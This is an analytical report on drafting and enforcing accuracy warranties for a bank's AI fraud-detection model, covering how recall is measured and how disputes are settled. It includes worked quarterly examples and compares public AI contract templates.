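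Esch and Jagers had to pay about $6.6 million over $3.13 million in false claims. Leaving prison aside, a scheme with that penalty makes money on average if the chance of getting caught is below about 47%.

A proof-of-loss condition can stop the bank from letting real frauds through, which label audits cannot do because those labels are true. The condition limits the payment to the loss that the bank can document, so three deliberate frauds cost the bank more than they bring in. It also reduces the gain from a few false labels to $500, although a bank that faked many labels could still profit. To claim $50,000 falsely, the bank would need about 100 false labels among roughly 200 recorded misses, and X would almost certainly find at least one by calling 15 of those cardholders at random. With only three false labels among 101, the same 15 calls would find one 39% of the time, but the bank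 would gain little from so few.

A policyholder who accepts a proof-of-loss condition usually loses the speed of parametric cover. The bank loses much less, because it has to wait 90 days for its labels anyway and its records already show the amount of each confirmed fraud. It should accept the condition in return for a lower premium.

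## Who decides when the parties dispute the measurement?

A bank and its vendor can disagree in good faith about whether recall fell below 95%. Suppose X samples 400 of the quarter's confirmed frauds and finds that the model missed 21, so recall is 94.75%. The vendor could raise any of six objections, each of which would lift measured recall above 95% if accepted.

| What is in dispute | The vendor's objection | Recall if the vendor is right |
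|---|---|---|
| Labels | Two of the missed payments were genuine purchases that the cardholders had forgotten | 95.2% |
| Sampling | X's sample has 100 account takeovers, 18 of them missed, when the agreed mix implies 80 | 95.6% |
| Excluded cases | Seven of the misses were among 25 frauds during a failure of the bank's software, which the contract excludes | 96.3% |
| Version tested | The vendor replaced the model during the quarter, and the new version missed only 3 of 150 | 98.0% |
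| Missing data | The log has no entry for five of the missed payments | 95.9% |
| Meaning of "fraud" | Cardholders made three of the missed payments themselves after a caller tricked them | 95.5% |

A single record can decide whether the vendor owes a penalty. Suppose the contract allows 20 misses in 400 and the initial count is 21. If the log turns out to contain an alarm for one of those misses, the vendor owes nothing. That record saves the vendor $100,000 under the all-or-nothing clause and $2,500 under the linear clause. A model with 96% recall would have exactly 20 or 21 misses in about 10% of quarters.

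The result is less clear if one of the 21 payments proves to be genuine. That payment drops out of the sample, leaving 20 misses among 399 frauds. The vendor is within a limit of 20 misses, but recall is 94.99%, below 95%. A contract that states the limit as both a number of misses and a recall percentage would contradict itself, so it should tell X to replace any dropped case with another chosen at random.

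### Agent, expert, arbitrator or court

A calculation agent, such as AIR for the Mexican and Jamaican bonds, usually has no power to settle a dispute about what the contract means. In *expert determination*, the parties appoint a specialist to decide a defined question and normally agree to accept the answer. Haynes Boone's *You do the maths* (2026) lists deciding whether goods meet performance criteria as a typical use. Arbitrators act as private judges whose awards courts will enforce.

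| Who decides | Speed | Finality | Grounds for challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation agent | Nine days for Hurricane Melissa, three and a half months for Patricia | Whatever the contract provides | Whatever the contract provides, often manifest error |
| Expert | Usually weeks or months | Normally binding | Fraud, manifest error or departure from instructions |
| Arbitrators | Usually months, often more than a year | Binding, and enforceable in most countries | Lack of authority or serious unfairness; in England sometimes an error of law |
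| Court | Often years | Open to appeal | Errors of law and, less often, of fact |

Courts can take years to resolve a dispute over a simple measurement. The National Archives' *AIC Ltd v Its Testing Services (UK) Ltd* describes a buyer's refusal to take gasoline that an inspector had certified as meeting its specification. The dispute was in the Swiss courts from April 1996 to December 2003. The seller won at first but lost on appeal.

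Expert determination is faster only if the parties agree that it applies. In *Dandara South East Limited v Medway Preservation Limited & Anor*, the contract gave an expert 30 working days to decide, but Dandara went to court to recover a £867,500 deposit, arguing that the clause didn't cover that dispute. The bank's contract should therefore list the questions that go to the expert, such as the six in the first table, and send everything else to arbitrators or a court.

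Parties have reason to choose arbitration when the evidence is sensitive. The Mauritian lawyers who contributed to DLA Piper's 2023 guide prefer it for parametric insurance because it is confidential, the subject is complex and the parties' reputations are at stake. They knew of no litigation over such policies in Mauritius. Arbitration also produces few public rulings, so the most useful precedents for a dispute about a model's recall come from other industries, including fuel and football.

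### What counts as a manifest error

Contracts often make an expert's decision final "in the absence of manifest error". The English Court of Appeal explained that phrase in February 2026, in a case about West Ham United's stadium. CMS's *Court of Appeal confirms test for “manifest error” in football expert determination* reports that the club's parent company, WH Holding, had to pay the public body that runs the stadium a share of the proceeds if its main owners sold shares above a certain value. In 2021 an investor bought some of their shares and paid a further £18 million for an option to buy more. An expert decided that the £18 million counted, which added £3.6 million to what WH Holding owed.

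A High Court judge found two manifest errors in the expert's reading of the formula. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling and let the expert's reading stand because it was arguable, although the court accepted that WH Holding's reading might be right. An error is manifest only if a limited investigation shows it to be so obvious "as to admit of no difference of opinion".

According to Macfarlanes' *Offside Ruling Reversed*, one reason for the result is that the parties had appointed the expert to resolve a dispute about the formula's meaning as well as to do the calculation. If X's only job is to count, the bank keeps its right to have a judge decide what "fraud" means. If the contract also lets X interpret the word, X's answer will probably bind both sides even if a judge would have reached a different one.

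The phrase doesn't guarantee a quick end to the dispute either. Hanke (2026) notes in *Manifesting grounds for challenge* that a court may hold an ordinary trial to decide whether the expert made an error and then whether it was manifest. WH Holding began its challenge in December 2023 and lost it 26 months later. Hanke contrasts this with a successful challenge in another 2026 case, *Nawaz-Khan v UAP Ltd*, in which the judge found that an expert had ignored the obvious meaning of a clause and produced an arithmetically incorrect result. If X wrote 12 misses where its own list showed 21, the bank should win easily.

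A bad sample is much harder to challenge. In 2018 an inspector certified that a cargo of fuel oil contained 0.04% sediment, against a limit of 0.1%. A later test found 0.37%. The inspector's samples had not represented the cargo the ship carried, but Birketts' *Septo Trading v Tintrade* reports that the High Court saw no obvious blunder, because such samples are difficult to take and the inspector had done its best. The judge still awarded the buyer $3.06 million, since the standard terms made the certificate binding only for invoicing. The Court of Appeal overturned the award. Males (2021), in *Septo Trading Inc. v Tintrade Ltd*, held that the standard terms conflicted with the parties' main agreement, which made the certificate binding without that limit.

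A result is easier to challenge when the inspector departed from the agreed method than when the inspector followed it and got a wrong answer. Steamship Mutual's *Cargo Quality* (2010) describes a cargo of gasoil whose contract named one density test. The inspectors used a newer, more accurate one, and both sides agreed that the cargo would have passed either. The Court of Appeal still ruled that the result did not bind the buyer. Any departure from instructions has this effect unless it is so trivial that it could make no difference to either party.

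This matters for AI because tools change every few months. If the contract names an AI judge and X replaces it with a better one, the losing party could have the whole result set aside. The contract should list acceptable substitutes or state how X may choose one.

### A standing committee for a whole market

The bank and its vendor would appoint an expert for one contract. The market for *credit default swaps* uses permanent committees instead. In such a swap, the seller pays the buyer if a named company or government suffers a *credit event*, such as bankruptcy. Until 2009, each buyer had to notify its own seller, who might deny that a credit event had happened. ISDA's *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), an independent review for the derivatives industry's trade association, explains that one such denial could delay a chain of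 linked contracts.

Five regional committees of banks and investment firms now decide, and their decisions bind everyone who trades on the standard terms. Some need 80% of the votes, and if a committee falls short, three independent specialists hear both sides and rule. Over the five years before the review, the committees dealt with 142 questions and answered about 57% of them within 30 days.

The members often hold swaps themselves, and the review identified this conflict of interest as the greatest risk in the system. Adding investment firms does not remove it, because they may have even more to gain from a particular answer than banks do. The voting rule helps a little. According to City AM's *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome*, eight banks and three investment firms have had votes on the Americas committee since April 2026, so the banks cannot reach 80%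 by themselves if all eleven vote.

In December 2025 the independent panel heard its first case in almost a decade, about the packaging group Ardagh. Enough of Ardagh's lenders had agreed to a debt restructuring to bind the rest, but the company had not yet carried it out. The External Review Panel's *Decision* (2025) shows that the panel had to consider whether a restructuring credit event had occurred as of four dates, from 7 October to 5 November, because the facts kept changing. South Square's *External Review Panel Confirms Restructuring Credit Event for Ardagh Packaging Finance Plc* reports that the panel heard the case on 9 December and ruled six days later that the agreement was enough. Jones Day, which represented the winning side, estimates in *Important Guidance on Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (2025) that the ruling affected 1,100 contracts worth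 more than $3.5 billion.

A committee like this makes sense when many contracts depend on the same event. The bank's recall matters only to its own contract and the insurance behind it, so a single expert is cheaper. But if a hundred vendors insured assistants built on one foundation model, a panel could decide once, for all of them, whether a new version of the model was worse. Its members should be independent from the start.

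### Measuring again

Most disputes about the bank's figures need a second measurement more than a legal ruling. The first step is to set a short deadline for objections. Under ISDA's *Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees Rules* (2023), each bank receives a sample of the trading data used to decide which banks sit on the swap committees. It has three business days to challenge the data, and an answer is due within five. Ten business days to object would be more realistic here, because the bank and its vendor have to look into individual payments. An objection should name the disputed cases and give the reason. The logs stay with their agreed custodian, and neither side may alter them.

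If the parties dispute the labels, two reviewers re-examine all 400 cases blind, as described earlier, and a third decides the cases on which they disagree. Suppose each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of true frauds, independently of the others. A single reviewer would then have a 66% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one of the 21 misses, which could be enough to reverse the result. With the third reviewer breaking ties, the chance falls to 14%, and the third would have to read only about 38 cases. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some cases are hard for every reviewer.

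If the dispute is about the sample, X draws another 400 frauds at random. It should add them to the first sample and set the limit at 40 misses in 800. Replacing the first sample would give a vendor that failed a second chance to pass by luck. A model with 94% recall passes the first test 23.5% of the time. Its overall chance of passing would rise to 41% with a replacement sample, but only to 27% with a combined one.

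The result needs a closing date, as the labels do. ISDA's rules handle late discoveries sensibly. If the data firm finds a material error after the deadline, the committees replace any bank seated because of the error, but that bank may finish the cases it has already started. Similarly, X could correct a late error in the next quarter's records and leave the settled quarter alone. Only fraud by one of the parties should reopen a settled quarter.

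The contract should name a second source for each record. If the vendor's log has no entry for five payments, X can check whether the bank's payment system received an alarm. If that record is missing too, X should count the case against whichever party had the duty to keep it, so that a vendor would gain nothing by losing its own log.

The vendor should pay whatever it does not dispute. If X reports 93% recall and the vendor accepts only that recall fell to 94%, the vendor owes $10,000 at once under the linear clause, and the other $10,000 is due only once the dispute is resolved. This rule works badly with an all-or-nothing payment, because the vendor either accepts the full $100,000 or disputes all of it.

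The parties could instead agree that the vendor pays X's full figure first and disputes it afterwards. In *Sara & Hossein Asset Holdings Ltd v Blacks Outdoor Retail Ltd* (2023), a landlord certified that a shop tenant owed £407,842.77 in service charges, and the lease made the certificate "conclusive" except for manifest or mathematical error or fraud. The majority of the UK Supreme Court held that the tenant had to pay immediately but could still sue to get money back. Paying first protects the bank if the vendor might run out of money during a long dispute. The contract should state whether X's figure is final or only determines who holds the money during the dispute, since both this case and the fuel oil case depended on that question.

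### Vague wording in a policy

When an insurance policy has two reasonable meanings, courts in many countries choose the one that favours the policyholder, because the insurer usually wrote the text. Lawyers call this rule *contra proferentem*, Latin for "against the one who puts it forward". American courts apply it strongly to insurance, although some make an exception for large companies that negotiated the wording. English courts tend to use it only when other ways of reading the text have not settled its meaning.

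Suppose the bank's policy pays if the model "detects fraud with less than 95% accuracy". The insurer would say that accuracy means the share of all decisions that are right, which stays above 99% even if the model catches only 93% of fraud. The bank would say that it means the share of fraud the model catches. Both readings are reasonable, so the rule that ambiguous wording is read against the insurer would probably get the bank paid. The same argument would help the bank if criminals had merely changed their methods and the insurer invoked an exclusion for "incomplete" data, like the one in Armilla's 2024 sample terms.

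A buyer should not rely on this rule. It cannot supply a threshold that a policy lacks, and it gives little help against a vendor if both companies drafted the warranty together. An expert clause can also cancel the advantage. If the policy lets an expert interpret it and the expert adopts the insurer's reading, a court is unlikely to find a manifest error when the wording supports that reading. Hanke suggests that parties can keep questions of interpretation out of a manifest error clause, and a policyholder has good reason to ask for this.

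### Evidence that one side wants to keep secret

The swap committees may rely only on information that is public or that they can publish, so a credit event can happen without enough admissible evidence to prove it. The problem has grown as companies borrow more from private lenders. The Credit Derivatives Governance Committee's *Minutes* (2026) record a February discussion of confidentiality agreements and a closed library of loan documents. Some members worried that firms outside the committees would know less than those inside. In July, the Governance Committee directed the swap committees to draft rules for receiving confidential documents (*Resolutions in Lieu of Meeting*, 2026).

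The bank's dispute is easier because only the two parties and perhaps an insurer need to trust the result, so the expert can see unpublished files. The expert rarely needs all of them. A dispute about labels requires the bank's investigation files but not the vendor's model. A dispute about the version requires the model's stored copy and its log, but not the cardholders' names. The bank can replace card numbers with codes, and the expert can give each side a list of cases with the label, the alarm and the reason for each decision.

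The parties should agree on confidentiality terms when they sign the contract, because a party that is losing a dispute has little reason to accept them. The bank should check in advance that data-protection law allows it to show customer records to the expert, and the vendor should get permission for its own disclosures from any company whose model it uses. If either party then withholds a file it promised to provide, the expert could decide the affected cases against it.

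## What does a complete trigger clause look like, and how does it behave?

A complete trigger for the bank's fraud model fits in a fifteen-line schedule attached to the main contract. The one below is an illustration, not legal advice. X is the audit firm. The sample of 400 frauds and the all-or-nothing payment are a simple first draft, and the four test quarters that follow show their drawbacks.

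### A specimen schedule

| Term | Wording | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The model scores the bank's card payments and raises an alarm at the score agreed at signing. | Changing the alarm score to raise recall |
| Excluded inputs | Payments that reach the model with a required field missing do not count. | The vendor paying for the bank's software faults |
| Metric | Recall is the number of confirmed frauds on which the model raised an alarm, divided by all confirmed frauds, without rounding. | Two readings of "accurate" |
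| False alarms | The vendor keeps alarms to 1.2% of payments and pays $5 for each false alarm above 8,080 a quarter. | High recall bought with false alarms |
| Labels | A payment is fraud if the cardholder did not authorise it. The bank's investigators decide, and X compares their decisions with the card networks' records. | False labels |
| Closing date | Labels become final 90 days after each payment. | Endless revision |
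| Window | X measures each calendar quarter once and reports within 10 business days of the last closing date. | Repeated checks until one fails |
| Sample | After the last closing date, X draws 320 stolen-number frauds and 80 account takeovers at random. A new type of fraud takes its current share of the 400. | Hand-picked cases; a penalty for a new mix |
| Breach | More than 20 misses in the 400 is a breach. | Arguments over statistical formulas |
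| Payment | The vendor pays $100,000 for a quarter in breach. | Arguments over the size of the loss |
| Cap | The vendor pays at most $100,000 a quarter. If two payments cover the same losses, it pays the larger. | Unlimited liability; paying twice |
| Retention | The bank bears the cost of the 5% of fraud that the promise allows. The vendor bears half of each payment itself and may insure the rest. | A fully insured vendor that never retrains |
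| Model changes | The vendor deposits each version with X and gives 30 days' notice of a new one. X reruns the deposited version every quarter. If the vendor switched without notice, it pays $500 for each extra fraud the new version missed. | Silent downgrades |
| Repair | The vendor has 60 days from X's report to restore 95% recall. A repair does not cancel a payment already due. If the repair fails, the bank may leave and recover prepaid fees. | A late repair that wipes out the claim |
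| Disputes | Either side may object within 10 business days, naming the cases. X re-examines caught and missed frauds alike. Its count is final except for manifest error, and arbitrators decide what the words mean. | One-sided review; years in court |

### Four quarters under the schedule

In each test quarter, the bank has 2,000 frauds, confirms all of them in time and sees no extra false alarms. The loss in the table is $500 for each missed fraud beyond the 100 that the promise allows.

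| Quarter | Recall on all 2,000 frauds | X's sample | Breach? | Vendor pays | Bank's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bad luck, no real decline | 95.8% | 22 misses, 94.5% | Yes | $100,000 | $0 |
| 2. A real fall | 92% | 32 misses, 92% | Yes | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| 3. Takeovers double | 93% | 16 misses, 96% | No | $0 | $20,000 |
| 4. Replacement without notice | 94% | 19 misses, 95.25% | No, but the model-change term applies | $20,000 | $10,000 |
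| Total | | | | $220,000 | $60,000 |

In the first quarter, the model misses 84 frauds, which is within its allowance, but 22 of them happen to be in the sample. The vendor has no good objection, because every label and every alarm in the sample is correct. With this sampling method, a model with 96% recall would trigger a false payment in about 11.6% of quarters. That is slightly less often than with simple random sampling, because fixing the number of takeovers removes one source of random variation.

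The bank bought the warranty for cases like the second quarter, but the result arrives late. If the quarter runs from April to June, the last labels close on 28 September, X reports in mid-October, and the repair period ends in mid-December. If recall stayed at 92% until then, the bank would have lost about $85,000 beyond the allowance since April, although the vendor would also owe a payment for each later quarter.

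In the third quarter, takeovers double as in the earlier example. X uses fixed numbers of each type and comes out at 96%, so the vendor owes nothing and the bank bears the $20,000. A simple random sample would have contained about 28 misses, and the vendor would have owed $100,000 even though the model had not changed.

Halfway through the fourth quarter, the vendor replaces the deposited version with a cheaper one without telling the bank. The deposited version misses 40 of the first 1,000 frauds, and the new one misses 80 of the next 1,000. The sample contains few of these misses, as about one sample in four would at this recall. When X reruns the deposited version on the stored payments, its alarms stop matching the log in the middle of the quarter. The deposited version would have missed only 40 of the later frauds, so the vendor owes $500 for each of the 40 extra misses. The total is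 twice the bank's loss in the table, because the deposited version would have left 20 of the 100 allowed misses unused.

### A larger sample and a stepped payout

The vendor pays almost as much over these four quarters as the $240,000 it charges the bank for a year of the model. The parties could have X count all 2,000 frauds, weighting the two types 80 to 20, and define a breach as recall below 95%. They could also use the stepped clause described earlier, which halves the payment when recall is between 90% and 95%.

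| Quarter | Bank's loss | 400 frauds, all-or-nothing | 2,000 frauds, all-or-nothing | 400 frauds, stepped | 2,000 frauds, stepped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bad luck | $0 | $100,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $0 |
| 2. Real fall | $30,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 3. New mix | $20,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 4. Replacement | $10,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | $220,000 | $200,000 | $120,000 | $100,000 |

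Counting every fraud barely changes the total, but it corrects both of the sample's errors. The vendor no longer pays for the first quarter, and the fourth becomes a breach. The stepped payout nearly halves the total but doesn't change which quarters count as breaches, so if X samples only 400 frauds, the vendor still pays $50,000 because of sampling error.

Even with both changes, the vendor pays the same $50,000 for 92% recall as for 94%. The linear clause described earlier, at $10,000 a point, would fit better. With all 2,000 frauds counted, the vendor would pay $30,000 for the second quarter and $20,000 for the fourth, where the model-change payment is larger than the $10,000 for the breach. That $50,000 total is the closest to the bank's loss. The bank and its vendor should therefore rewrite the sample and payment lines first. None of these changes helps the bank in the third quarter,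 so it would need its own insurance against a change in the mix.

### What published model terms leave blank

Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) reports that more deals now include accuracy thresholds and duties to fix poor outputs, but that the thresholds take a long time to write. Published templates save little of that time.

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a working document that public bodies attach to a fuller contract. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (Bridge, Costales and colleagues, 2026) contains a model agreement that favours corporate buyers. Its co-authors include in-house lawyers at Caterpillar and the bank Capital One. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template* is for Australian government buyers of cloud-based AI.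 *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is a draft clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US government.

| | European Commission | Bridge and colleagues | Digital Transformation Agency | GSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required accuracy | "Appropriate"; the parties describe the level in an annex | A blank percentage for each task | No suggested figure; suggested minimums cover uptime and incidents | None |
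| Test | Supplier tests before delivery; buyer may audit once a year | Provider measures, by a method still to be drafted | Acceptance tests, repeated after each modification | Government's own benchmarks, which it need not disclose |
| New version | New assessment after a "substantial modification" | Advance notice; buyer may keep a version for 12 months | 90 days' notice | Reasonable efforts to give 30 days' access to a major new version before the switch |
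| Remedy for poor accuracy | Corrective action; default if the supplier misses a repair deadline set after an audit | Exit and refund after two failed periods in a row | Price reductions that the parties set; repair plan | Government may stop using the system |

Article 8 of the European clauses requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and leaves the details to Annex G, which contains only the instruction "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." Under Article 8, the annex should also contain the metrics, but the instruction doesn't mention them. A public body that wrote only "95%" there would have the same problem as the bank with its "at least 95% accurate" clause. A missing accuracy level also weakens the rule on new versions. A change that the first assessment didn't foresee counts as a substantial modification only if it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose, and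 without an accuracy level nobody can tell whether a cheaper model still complies.

Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls Article 8 "an empty shell" and argues that the few public buyers skilled enough to complete the annexes would hardly need the clauses. That criticism is fair for the accuracy terms, but the clauses also require the supplier to keep the system's logs for the whole contract and to cooperate with an independent auditor, and a performance trigger depends on both. The clauses contain no payment or liability terms, so the parties would have to put the $100,000 in the main contract.

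The bank's model would probably fall outside the high-risk version anyway. The EU's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, classifies credit scoring as a high-risk use but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* includes a light version for AI that isn't high-risk. According to Sanchez-Graells, the 2023 edition of that version had no default terms on corrective action or audits, so a buyer that started from it could overlook them. The gap also matters to private companies, which increasingly use the clauses as a reference for their contracts, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*.

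Bridge and colleagues come closest to the specimen clause. They tell buyers to accept that accuracy promises are statistical and to specify the measurement method in detail. However, their schedule for that method is a placeholder marked "to be drafted", and their service credits apply only to downtime. If the bank wrote 95% recall into that schedule, it would receive no credit for a single quarter at 92%. After a second such quarter in a row, it could end the contract and get a refund of prepaid fees. It could also sue for its losses, because the credits are not its only remedy.

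Two of the toolkit's reporting terms would also work badly for fraud detection. The provider must send a report within 15 days of the end of each measurement period, before most of the bank's 90-day labels are final. Disputes are settled using the provider's own measurement data, which is surprising in a document written for buyers. The toolkit deals better with the unannounced replacement, because the bank could insist on its chosen version for 12 months and reject changes that make the service materially worse.

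The Australian template excuses a missed service level if an event outside the seller's reasonable control caused it. A vendor could argue that this covers criminals who change their methods, and then the bank would get nothing for the second quarter. The template also requires 90 days' notice before the seller retrains a model, which is too long to wait when a new wave of fraud begins.

Under the GSA draft, the government can keep its benchmarks secret, so the vendor cannot train on them or check the results. Secret benchmarks are a reasonable basis for suspending a system but a poor one for demanding money. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a later version that focuses on data safeguards for large language models and requires written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause.

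The bank could put the specimen's measurement lines in Annex G of the European clauses or in the toolkit's empty schedule. It would then have to delete any template term that contradicts them, starting with the one that uses the provider's data to settle disputes. In the Australian template, the bank should limit the seller's excuse to the excluded inputs.
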